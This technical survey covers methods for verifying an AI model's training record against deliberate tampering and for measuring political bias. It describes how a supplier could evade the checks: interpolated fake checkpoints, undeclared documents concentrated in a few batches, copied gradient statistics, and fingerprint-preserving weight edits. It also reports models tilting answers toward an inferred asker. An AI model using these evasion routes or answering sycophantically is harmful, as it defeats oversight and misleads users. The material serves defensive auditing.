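A supplier can hide the jump between two spliced runs by inventing checkpoints between them. Given a checkpoint A from one run and B from the other, it can mix them in different proportions:

W = a·B + (1 − a)·A

Raising a in small steps from 0 to 1 turns one large jump into several ordinary-looking ones. Choi and colleagues also chose proportions that made the loss on held-out documents look normal. But the invented checkpoints showed no extra memorization of the documents that the record placed just before them, and a 1% sample was enough to reveal this. The team got the same result with the 1-billion-weight Pythia model after inventing the checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th.

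The forger could improve the invented checkpoints by briefly training each one on the documents declared for it. Choi and colleagues expect this extra training to move the weights a long way, which might produce a new spike in the distances.

Memorization helps to confirm a splice even when the record contains no invented checkpoints. A model trained as its record describes still shows some memorization of documents from several segments back, though less than of recent ones. In the spliced GPT-2 record, memorization of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the join because the second model had never trained on the first model's recent data. Checking for this requires testing each segment's documents on several checkpoints, and the 1.3% does not include those tests.

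### Undeclared documents

The memorization test can't detect documents that the verifier doesn't know about. If the supplier trains on everything it declared and also on undeclared leaflets, the model still memorizes the declared documents as expected, and nobody measures its loss on the leaflets. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test showed no difference even when the team had added 50% more data to a segment. Liu and Sharma try to solve this problem with evidence that the trainer produces during training.

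Large enough additions show up in the plot of distances, as the GitHub text did. The supplier could remove an equal number of declared documents to keep the distance normal, but the test for skipped documents might catch the removal.

The agency's case is much harder than the ones Choi and colleagues tried. If the supplier put 100 leaflets into each of three segments, the leaflets would make up less than 0.1% of the documents in those segments. The smallest addition in the experiments was about 3%.

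The agency can at least guess what the undeclared documents might be. It could collect 100 of the party's leaflets and measure their ΔM in every segment, which would take very little computation. If the supplier had trained on them in segment 300, ΔM should rise there for most of them.

This extension of the method is untested and could produce false alarms. In a search of 1,000 segments, a result as unusual as 65 leaflets out of 100 above the median would turn up about twice by chance. Because the leaflets resemble each other, they could also all rise together in a segment that only contains news about the party. If the supplier used leaflets that the agency didn't collect, the search might find nothing.

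### Larger and newer models

The 2023 experiments used small models of up to 1 billion weights, and the memorization effect was clearer in the larger ones. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low, and almost disappeared in the smallest Pythia model. In the largest Pythia model, it was still clear in the last checkpoints, even with a sample of 0.1% of the documents.

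*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) extended the evidence to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, about the size of the agency's. The calculation was almost the same, comparing the model's improvement on a batch of documents with its improvement on held-out ones. Larger models memorized more strongly and for longer. How strongly a model memorized a batch depended on the batch's place in the training order and on the learning rate.

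The method assumes that if the model had not trained on a batch, it would have improved on that batch as much as on the held-out documents. This is plausible if the held-out documents are chosen at random. It is less safe if the trainer can pick them, so the method prevents this by using a seed derived from the data.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reports that attacks designed to tell whether a Pythia model had trained on a particular text did little better than guessing. It attributes this to the enormous datasets, the small number of times each text appears, and the unclear boundary between texts inside and outside the training set. A verifier with a training record has an easier task because it can test many documents together and compare the checkpoints just before and after the model supposedly saw them.

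Neither result shows whether the test would catch a cheat in a large model. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps, and at each step they added a second gradient g_target to the honest one:

g = g_honest + λ·g_target

The second gradient came from text in which a wrong word replaced the right one, and λ set its strength, from 0 to 1. The experiment used 100 cases where the model narrowly preferred the right word to find the strongest attack that would still pass each check.

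| Check | Average rise in the wrong word's score | Cases where the wrong word won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 86% |
| Memorization test | 0.290 | 86% |
| Replay of every step, comparing weights | 0.00013 | 0% |

The memorization test roughly halved the strength of the manipulation, but it didn't prevent any of the successes. This fits what Choi and colleagues said about added data, because the second gradient amounts to training on undeclared text. The cases were also easy to manipulate, because the two words were almost tied from the start.

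Su and colleagues tested only their own version of the memorization check, on segments of 10 steps, and left out the plot of distances. They were also comparing the check with a system of their own. They therefore didn't test the full 2023 protocol, but their result suggests that a supplier could change selected answers without leaving a trace in the declared documents.

Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the manipulation. In a training run of 10,000 steps, the manipulation changed all ten targeted answers, while the share of words the model predicted correctly moved by only 0.024 percentage points. A verifier watching for a sudden change in the average loss would probably miss it too.

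### Gradient statistics

*SciCheck* uses gradients instead of checkpoints. At every step, the trainer records about 15 summary numbers, such as the loss and the overall size of the gradient. The verifier does a reference training run, records the same measurements and checks whether the trainer's numbers are similar.

The most useful of these numbers is the effective signal, which measures how far the entries of a gradient agree in sign:

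η = ḡ² / q

Here ḡ is the average of the gradient's entries, one for each weight, and q is the average of their squares. Suppose a gradient has ten entries, all equal to 1. Both averages are 1, so η is 1. If somebody flips the sign of one entry, ḡ falls to 0.8 while q stays at 1, and η falls to 0.64.

In general, flipping a share s of the signs at random multiplies the effective signal by about (1 − 2s)². *SciCheck* rejects a run if its average signal is less than 40% of the reference run's:

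| Share of signs flipped | Predicted signal left | Runs that this check rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | None on the physics data or the digits, 29% on the cats and dogs |
| 30% | 16% | All |
| 50% | 0% | All |

This detects one kind of sabotage well, but it is of little use to the agency, because flipping signs at random would damage the model without favouring any party, and adding leaflets doesn't flip any signs.

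*SciCheck* also trains a second program on the reference run to recognise unusual combinations of the numbers. In random pairs of one honest run and one run with corrupted training data, this program rated the corrupted run as more unusual 98% of the time on the physics data and every time on the digits.

The three detectors tested in *SciCheck* failed when the trainer had stopped early and invented the rest of the record by copying the numbers from the last honest epoch and adding a little noise. Given random pairs of one fabricated run and one honest run, each detector rated the fabricated run as more unusual at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate check for repeated numbers never raised an alarm, because the noise hid the repetition.

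No threshold can solve this problem, because the copied numbers come from honest training. A supplier could even train a clean model just to obtain its statistics and submit them with a different model. As future work, *SciCheck* suggests recalculating the numbers whenever the verifier replays a segment and comparing them with those the trainer submitted. That would connect the statistics to the actual training, but only in the replayed segments.

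The method also depends heavily on the reference run. *SciCheck* used the statistics alone and set the thresholds to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, but with new reference runs it rejected an average of 5.2% to 9.6% of them, depending on the type of network. A few unusual reference runs caused most of the excess. Using several reference runs would help, but the agency would do better to spend the money on replaying all 1,000 segments.

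### Choosing the segments to replay

The protocol of Choi and colleagues checks every segment for four warning signs: documents that don't fit the declared order, a high bound on skipped documents, a jump in the held-out loss, and an unusual distance between checkpoints. The verifier replays the segments that show any of these, along with some chosen at random, partly to catch a trainer who added data to every segment.

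They leave open how to set most of the thresholds, which matters when there are many segments. If each of the four tests wrongly flags 1% of honest segments, the agency could have up to 40 false alarms among its 1,000 segments, and checking them would take most of its 50 replays. The agency would probably do better to rank the segments by how unusual they look, replay the top 20, and draw the other 30 at random.

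This split is more likely to catch a splice, invented checkpoints or a large addition, but less likely to catch a small addition. If three segments contain leaflets and none looks unusual, 30 random replays have about a 9% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 14% for 50 random replays.

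## Certificates and cryptographic proofs made during training

The agency runs replays and checkpoint tests after the supplier has finished training, and does most of the work itself. The supplier can instead produce evidence at every update while it trains the model. The supplier then does most of the work, and the agency only has to check the evidence. This also lets the agency examine single updates rather than whole segments.

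### A record of every update

Liu and Sharma built Training Witnesses for researchers who want to prove that they trained on the data they declared. A small program, here called the attester, runs on the trainer's own machine. For each update, it:

1. records a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimizer state and a short fingerprint of the weights;
2. lets the trainer carry out the update, then records the new optimizer hash and the new fingerprint;
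3. computes a random number from these entries and a secret, which decides whether to check the update;
4. if so, restores the earlier state, repeats the declared training step on the declared batch and compares the results;
5. signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, and discards the signing key.

The trainer must commit to the result of an update before learning whether it will be checked. The trainer can't replace a record later, because doing so would break the hash chain and the key for that record no longer exists.

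The verifier confirms the signatures, checks that each update starts where the previous one ended, and looks for the delivered model's fingerprint and hash in the chain. One processor core can do this, reading the chain as a stream without storing it.

Rounding differences are less of a problem here than in a later replay. The attester repeats the step immediately, on the same processors and with the same compiled program, so its result should match an honest trainer's.

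The trainer also commits to that compiled program. The verifier doesn't need to see it, but the system limits its size because a program large enough to contain the leaflets could train the model on them even if they appeared in no batch.

The record lets a verifier search for a particular text as well. For every run of L consecutive tokens t₁ to t_L, the attester stores

H = t₁·aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂·aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L (mod p)

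where a is a fixed number, p is a large prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. With a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 3, 1, 4 give 314 mod 97 = 23. The agency could compute these values for a party leaflet and look them up without seeing the rest of the dataset. A reworded leaflet would produce different values, so the search would miss it.

### Fingerprinting the weights

Hashing every weight after every update would slow training down. The attester instead multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns, and hashes the product:

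r = θQ

This turns each row of weights into a few weighted sums. Suppose a row has three weights and Q has a single column, (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The fingerprint of that row is then

r = ⅔·w₁ + ⅔·w₂ + ⅓·w₃

Changing just one weight changes r, because none of the multipliers is zero. Someone who wants to alter the weights and keep r the same has to change at least two of them so that the effects on r cancel out, for example by raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₃ by 0.2.

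Each extra column adds an equation that an attacker has to satisfy. With 41 columns, the attacker has to change at least 42 weights in the same row and satisfy all 41 equations at once. Q comes from random numbers, so it has no connection to the training data. An update on an undeclared leaflet moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on that leaflet, and that direction is extremely unlikely to satisfy all the equations.

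A row of 4,096 weights has to satisfy only 41 equations, so many changes to it would leave the fingerprint the same, and an attacker could deliberately look for one using Q, which is in the record. Liu and Sharma tried this attack on a model with 100 million weights. They searched for changes that would alter its predictions on chosen texts but preserve its predictions on training texts, and allowed only changes that should cancel out in the fingerprint. All the altered models they reported still failed the comparison, presumably because rounding left small traces. They claim only that the fingerprint resists simple attacks of this kind, and a more careful attacker might do better.

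### Costs and detection rates

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, checking 1% of updates. In the largest test, on two H100 processors, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, far fewer than in a full pretraining run. The set-up also suited the system, because the attester could copy data during time the processors already spent waiting for each other.

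To measure detection, the team replaced, added or removed training sequences, spreading the changes evenly over the run. The system almost always caught these changes at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. These changes include additions, which the memorization test of Choi and colleagues misses.

The sampling formula for replays gives the same picture. If a check exposes every false update, a trainer with n false updates gets caught with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

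| False updates | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Suppose the supplier hid 300 leaflets, one per batch, in three of the 1,000 segments. Checking 1% of updates would catch the supplier 95% of the time. Replaying 1% of the segments takes about the same computation but would catch it only about 3% of the time, because all the false updates are in those three segments.

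The supplier could avoid this by putting 100 leaflets into each of three batches. Only three updates would then be false, and the chance of catching one would fall back to 3%. To raise it to 95%, the attester would have to check about 63% of all updates. Liu and Sharma's experiments don't cover this case, because they spread the changes evenly.

A trainer might also restart until the random checks miss every false update. The protocol prevents this by having the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that, at a 1% checking rate, a dishonest trainer would need about 100 full training runs to succeed. This seems too optimistic, because 37% of runs with 100 false updates would pass, so the trainer would need fewer than three attempts on average. The agency should therefore require registration.

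The percentages in the table also depend on each check exposing a false update, but the mathematical guarantee is weaker. A check compares the full optimizer state and the fingerprint, but only one randomly chosen weight. If a change affects a thousandth of the weights and leaves the optimizer state and fingerprint intact, a check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. The table is a reasonable guide to ordinary training on a leaflet, which would change both the optimizer state and the fingerprint, but a poor guide to careful edits of the weights.

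### Who controls the attester

The supplier owns the machine on which the attester runs. Liu and Sharma allow for a trainer who controls the training code, data, memory and storage, but they assume that the trainer can't subvert the attester. A supplier who extracted the attester's secrets could predict which updates it would check, or sign a record of training that never took place.

The version covered by the security proof can run the attester in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. The version that was built and measured uses white-box cryptography instead, because it is faster. White-box cryptography hides the keys and the logic in a deliberately obscure program, but there is no mathematical guarantee that an expert can't work them out. The overhead of 1.19 times was measured on this version, which has the weaker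 guarantee.

The faster version also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code. It checks its own functions for tampering, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as "best-effort".

They gave the software to an agent running the AI model Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They say this was not a professional security audit, and a supplier with months to work on a forgery and a contract at stake would be a more serious opponent.

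As with replay, the verifier also needs a trustworthy copy of the starting weights, because the attester records only what follows.

### Proofs that hide the data and the weights

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the supplier commits to the data and the weights, then proves that a stated training procedure produces those weights from that data. The proof reveals neither the data nor the weights, and anyone can check it without trusting any program on the supplier's machine. FlashProve uses similar cryptography to prove a model's answers rather than its training.

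Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. An old method for checking matrix multiplication, Freivalds' algorithm, shows how. Suppose somebody claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and A·B = C = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The verifier picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes B·r = (17, 23), then A·(B·r) = (63, 143). Since C·r is also (63, 143), the claim passes. If somebody had changed the 22 to 23, C·r would be (65, 143) and the claim would fail. For large matrices, this takes much less work than multiplying A by B, and repeating it with new random numbers makes a mistake very unlikely to escape.

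Proofs of training use more elaborate methods based on the same idea. One, the sumcheck protocol, reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random questions. The supplier must also prove that every value in the calculation matches its commitments.

Rounding causes a problem here because A·(B·r) and C·r add floating-point numbers in different orders. Existing proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers, as FlashProve does.

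Most of the computing resources go into making the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation, which for training includes all the gradients. Proving a single LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so an 80-gigabyte processor can do it only one layer at a time.

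Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, and Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, proved full training of much smaller networks. The table also includes VeriLoRA, a system for fine-tuning whose costs Xia and colleagues report:

| System | What the trainer proves | Model | Proving time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Full training | Image classifier, 10 million weights, batches of 16 | 15 minutes |
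| Sun and colleagues | Full training | 8-layer network, 10 million weights, batches of 64 | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |

The first two figures aren't directly comparable because the networks differ. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also combine the proofs for all updates into one proof. It is 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds however long the training lasted.

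At 15 minutes per update, proving a run as long as Pythia's 143,000 steps would take about four years. The agency's model is also 700 times larger than the one in that experiment, so proving its pretraining this way would be too expensive for anyone.

Proofs are more promising for the contractor's fine-tuning. Each VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers, but LoRA fine-tuning can be short. If the contractor adapted the agency's model in 1,000 steps, one A100 processor would need roughly 34 to 69 hours to prove them all. The proofs would show how the contractor trained the matrices B and A, which comparing files can't do.

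*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar proof, which fails if the trainer uses a document from outside the approved set, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. The trainer can also prove that it kept to agreed quotas. The agency might use a quota to cap the share of documents from any one political source, provided somebody has labelled the sources correctly.

The training procedure usually isn't secret. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs show that the trainer followed a public algorithm. A supplier that regards its training methods as its main advantage may object to making them public.

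Proving every update takes more computation the longer training runs. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) look for an alternative in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. Xia and colleagues describe a system with a similar aim, which proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of the number of training updates. But a model trained on the declared data plus 300 leaflets could easily reach the same score, so this proof would not answer the agency's question.

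### A claim about the largest models

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) claim in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a working prototype for the largest models could be ready in about 36 months. They estimate the overhead during training at less than 10%.

One proposal reduces the computation needed by proving only a sample of the work. Before training, the supplier commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, and a device attached to the network cables hashes the traffic between machines. This device should belong to the auditor, so that the supplier can't invent calculations. The auditor later picks some steps, and the supplier repeats them and proves that randomly chosen results are correct. The proof would cover the actual floating-point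 arithmetic.

Peigné and colleagues estimate the costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million and 100,000 steps. They propose the following mix of checks:

| Check | Number | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $36,000 |
| A complete step | 10 | $140,000 |

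The total of $326,000 is 0.33% of the budget, but it pays for complete proofs of only 10 of the 100,000 steps. Each complete proof would occupy 1,024 processors for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving all the steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

Suppose 300 of the steps included undeclared leaflets. Proving ten randomly chosen steps in full would have about a 3% chance of including one of those 300. Proving 500 steps would raise the chance to 78% and cost $7 million, and proving 1,000 would raise it to 95% and cost $14 million. Checking single operations would mostly not help, because a model can process an undeclared leaflet with correct arithmetic. The auditor has to compare the inputs with the committed dataset.

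Comparing inputs works well if the supplier used far more data than it declared. According to Peigné and colleagues, 7 random comparisons give a 99% chance of catching a supplier that used twice the declared amount, and 49 are enough if it used 10% more. By the same reasoning, a 99% chance of finding one of 300 leaflets among the agency's roughly 146 million training sequences would take over 2 million comparisons. The proposal is therefore much better suited to its main purpose, enforcing limits on training computation, than to finding a small political addition.

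Even these figures are uncertain. The team measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% from exactly repeatable training, but only for a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors. Splitting individual layers across processors, as the largest runs often do, could add another 6% to 10%, though the team expects to avoid most of this. The figures for proving are also estimates, and they depend on an assumed speed that the team says may be optimistic.

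The design also requires proving the gradient calculation of a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. Peigné and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They also expect hardware faults to silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 results in a run of this size, so an auditor would need a way to distinguish such faults from cheating. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models.

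The word "possible" in the title is therefore fair for a research plan, but the cost figures don't suggest that proving a whole training run is practical. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more cautious. It proposes that verifiers repeat sampled work in isolated facilities, and lists zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if they mature.

### Chips that sign what they run

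Another option is to rely on the processor. A trusted execution environment is a protected mode in which the owner of a machine can't read or change a running program. The chip hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash with a private key stored inside the chip. A verifier can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

To verify training with a chip's signature, the supplier and the agency would agree on a training program that hashes every batch it reads and the weights it produces. The signature would show that this program ran, and the program's output would list the data. The agency would have to inspect the program beforehand, because the chip would also sign for a program that accepted extra batches without listing them.

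Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that NVIDIA's graphics processors already offer such a mode, called Confidential Computing. It could let two parties run a program they both approve without giving either access to sensitive data. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They also point out that anyone who extracts a chip's private key could fake its reports. They are discussing location reports, but a stolen key would undermine reports about training in the same way.

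A stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secure processor beside the AI chip, where it can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody opened it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and added to existing chips. Peigné and colleagues expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, but their estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole data centres.

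Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, unlike cryptographic proofs. How much it slows the training of a large language model is harder to estimate, because that depends on how many chips have to exchange protected data. Peigné and colleagues say that NVIDIA's protected mode can't yet hash all the traffic between chips in one machine at the speed their protocol needs.

### Choosing among them

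The three approaches ask the agency to trust different things:

| | Training Witnesses, faster version | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | At most 1.19 times the training time in the largest test | About 1,000 times the training time for LoRA steps | Expected to be low, but no firm figure for large models |
| Confidentiality | Hides the training program, but the verifier needs the starting and final weights and can test guesses about the data | Hides data and weights, but usually not the procedure | Can hide data and weights from outsiders |
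| What the agency must trust | The supplier can't subvert the attester | The cryptography and the software that implements it | The chip maker, the protected mode and the secrecy of the keys |
| Largest model demonstrated | 2 billion weights, pretraining | 13 billion weights for LoRA, about 10 million for full training | No clear benchmark for full training |

The agency already has the weights, so keeping them confidential matters little to it. For its next model, it could ask the supplier to use Training Witnesses during pretraining, ideally with the attester running in a protected mode on the chip. Liu and Sharma haven't tested that combination, but it should make the attester harder to subvert. For later fine-tuning by the contractor, the agency could ask for a zero-knowledge proof of every step, since a few days of processor time may be acceptable.

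## Measuring deliberate bias and tracing when it entered

Proofs of training can establish which data and steps produced a model, but not whether its answers favour a party. The agency has to measure that directly and then find out when any bias appeared.

Deliberate bias is an intended but undisclosed shift in a model's answers. A model can also lean to one side without anyone intending it, because its training text leans that way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three families of open models. Every dataset contained between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers (r = 0.88). This makes ordinary data a serious alternative explanation for any tilt, although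 a correlation over eight issues doesn't prove that the data caused the answers.

A developer may also shape political answers openly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company trains its models to have, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Users can object to such a policy, but they know about it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is a less clear case. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values". That general rule is public, but outsiders had to experiment to find out which topics it affected.

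Measuring a model's answers can reveal that they have shifted, but not whether anyone intended the shift. To establish intent, the agency would need other evidence, such as messages between employees or the evaluation scores saved during training.

### Building a profile of answers

A profile of answers is the set of scores a model gets on fixed questions under fixed conditions. The most useful questions come in matched versions that differ in one detail, such as "What are the best arguments for party A's housing plan?" and the same question about party B. The detail can also be a social group or a product. A warm answer about party A is weak evidence by itself, since its plan may really have more to recommend it. The agency should therefore look at the gap between the two versions, and at how that gap differs between the models:

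D = score(A) − score(B)

shift = D_deployed − D_baseline

If the baseline's answers score 7 for party A and 6 for party B, and the deployed model's answers score 8 and 5, the gap has grown from 1 to 3, a shift of 2. Subtracting the baseline's gap removes any real difference in quality between the two plans.

Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. The company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in a pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It was one of the six models tested, so it also graded its own answers. The share of even-handed pairs ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

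OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models did well on calm questions but worse on angry ones, and were most biased on angry liberal ones, a pattern that a profile with only calm questions would have missed.

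OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's everyday responses show any sign of political bias, partly because few questions are political. The agency would learn little from a random sample of its traffic, since most of it is probably about parking permits. It should still include some indirectly political questions in its test. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price.

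Both models need the same settings for picking words. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the output won't change when that answer's probability drops from 90% to 60%, so it is better to sample many answers to each question. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They combined six wordings of each statement with twelve different instructions and sampled every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement.

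The test also has to keep the apparent asker the same. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 500 questions that divide American voters, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. This changed when a single sentence introduced the asker:

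| Who asks | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as a university researcher moved each model's results by at most 5 points, possibly because the models already responded as if a researcher were asking. When the team asked them to describe the person behind an ordinary test question, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic.

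If the agency changed the introduction between two tests, the model might adapt its answers, and the agency could easily mistake this for tampering. The agency should word the questions the way citizens do and run the whole set with several kinds of asker, because a contractor might tilt the answers for only some citizens. Even then, a profile of the model's answers will usually miss a backdoor.

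The scorers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. The agency can shuffle the answers from both models together and replace the parties' names with letters. If a model does the scoring, the agency has to use the same version throughout, or a change in the scoring model could look like a change in the deployed model.

Model graders are consistent with one another. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But graders can agree and still be wrong, and some of the disagreements were serious. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This affected Llama 4's score most. People should therefore rescore a random sample.

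The agency also needs questions the supplier has never seen, since a supplier can train a model to do well on a known test. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, which lets others repeat the test but also prepare for it. The agency could publish half of its questions and withhold the rest, releasing only a hash of the withheld questions before training starts. It could later use the hash to prove that it hadn't picked those questions to suit its complaint. But once the agency types a withheld question into the chat page, the contractor can read it in the server's logs.

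### Testing for a shift

Suppose the agency has 1,000 matched questions, counting both versions as one question. It puts them to its stored copy of W₁₀₀₀ and to the deployed model, and a scorer marks each pair of answers as favouring party A, party B or neither. For 880 questions, both models get the same mark. For 90, the deployed model's mark is further towards party A, and for 30 it is further away. The net shift is

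(90 − 30) / 1,000 = 6 percentage points

The unchanged questions carry no information about the direction of a shift, so McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the other 120. If the two models were really the same, each of these would be equally likely to move either way, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in n tosses has a standard deviation of √n, so

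z = (90 − 30) / √(90 + 30) ≈ 5.5

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 25 million comparisons. Random word choice doesn't invalidate the test, because it moves answers in both directions equally often.

The calculation does assume that the questions are independent. If the agency wrote ten questions on each of 100 topics, one changed opinion about rent control could move several answers at once. With m questions per topic and a correlation of ρ between the changes within a topic, z shrinks by a factor of

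√(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this is about 1.9, and z falls from 5.5 to 2.8. A z that large would occur by chance about once in 200 comparisons. A thousand questions on a thousand topics would provide much better evidence.

W₁₀₀₀ is the last model in the record, so a clear shift from it means that something changed afterwards. The contractor may have altered the weights or the instructions, and the agency can tell which by testing the deployed weights without the instructions. Converting the model to a more compact format can also cause a shift, as happened with a model whose makers had worked to change its political slant.

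### R1 1776

In 2025 the search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 further and released the result as R1 1776. The model's description, *R1 1776*, states that the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and a classifier picked out 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity then wrote factual answers to these prompts and trained the model on those answers.

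The same article reports the company's results on 1,000 sensitive prompts. DeepSeek-R1 censored about 85% of them and R1 1776 censored none. If 850 responses changed in one direction and none in the other, McNemar's test would give a z of about 29. The two models scored almost the same on four ordinary tests of language and mathematics. The largest difference was in competition mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.96% and R1 1776 scored 79.8%.

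Perplexity announced what it was doing, so this wasn't deliberate bias as defined here, and many people would call it the removal of a bias. But a supplier could presumably use the same technique to add a political bias with a similar number of examples, and a buyer who looked only at ordinary test scores wouldn't notice.

The size of such a change depends heavily on the questions. In Perplexity's test, the related model DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73% of the prompts. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 other prompts and found it censored about 13%. The paper selected prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored, which makes DeepSeek-R1 look worse than its relatives. Perplexity's judges also counted evasive answers as censorship. The agency should therefore settle its questions and scoring rules before it sees any answers.

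A fixed set of questions can also miss whole topics. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) begin a model's answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let the model continue. They collect the topics it names, check separately whether it refuses questions about them, and use those topics to find more. On a model with public training data, the method found over 80% of the 36 topics that the model's makers had trained it to refuse.

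They then tried a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The 16-bit copy answered questions on all the politically sensitive topics, but an 8-bit copy refused questions on ten groups of topics. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit copy but served the 8-bit one to customers. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Rounding the weights had brought the censorship back, apparently without anyone intending it.

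*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of how stable political test scores are, starts from the expectation that such rounding matters less in larger models. The agency shouldn't rely on this, since its model is only a tenth as large as the one that regained its censorship. If the contractor serves a compressed version of W₁₀₀₀, the agency should use an identically compressed copy as the baseline, so that compression can't explain the shift.

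### How much honest runs differ

The same 6 points are much weaker evidence if the baseline is a reference run. The agency would use one to find out whether W₁₀₀₀ was already tilted when the supplier delivered it. But even honest runs with different seeds produce different models. Suppose their scores scatter around an average with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and W₁₀₀₀ lies 6 points from that average:

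6 / 2.5 = 2.4 standard deviations

About one honest run in 60 would fall at least this far out. McNemar's test comparing W₁₀₀₀ with any single reference run could still give a z of 5.5, but that would only confirm that two separately trained models answer differently. Asking more questions wouldn't help either, because the scatter between runs comes from training.

The agency would also have to estimate the average and the scatter from a few runs. With four reference runs and the same figures, an honest model would look this unusual about 12% of the time.

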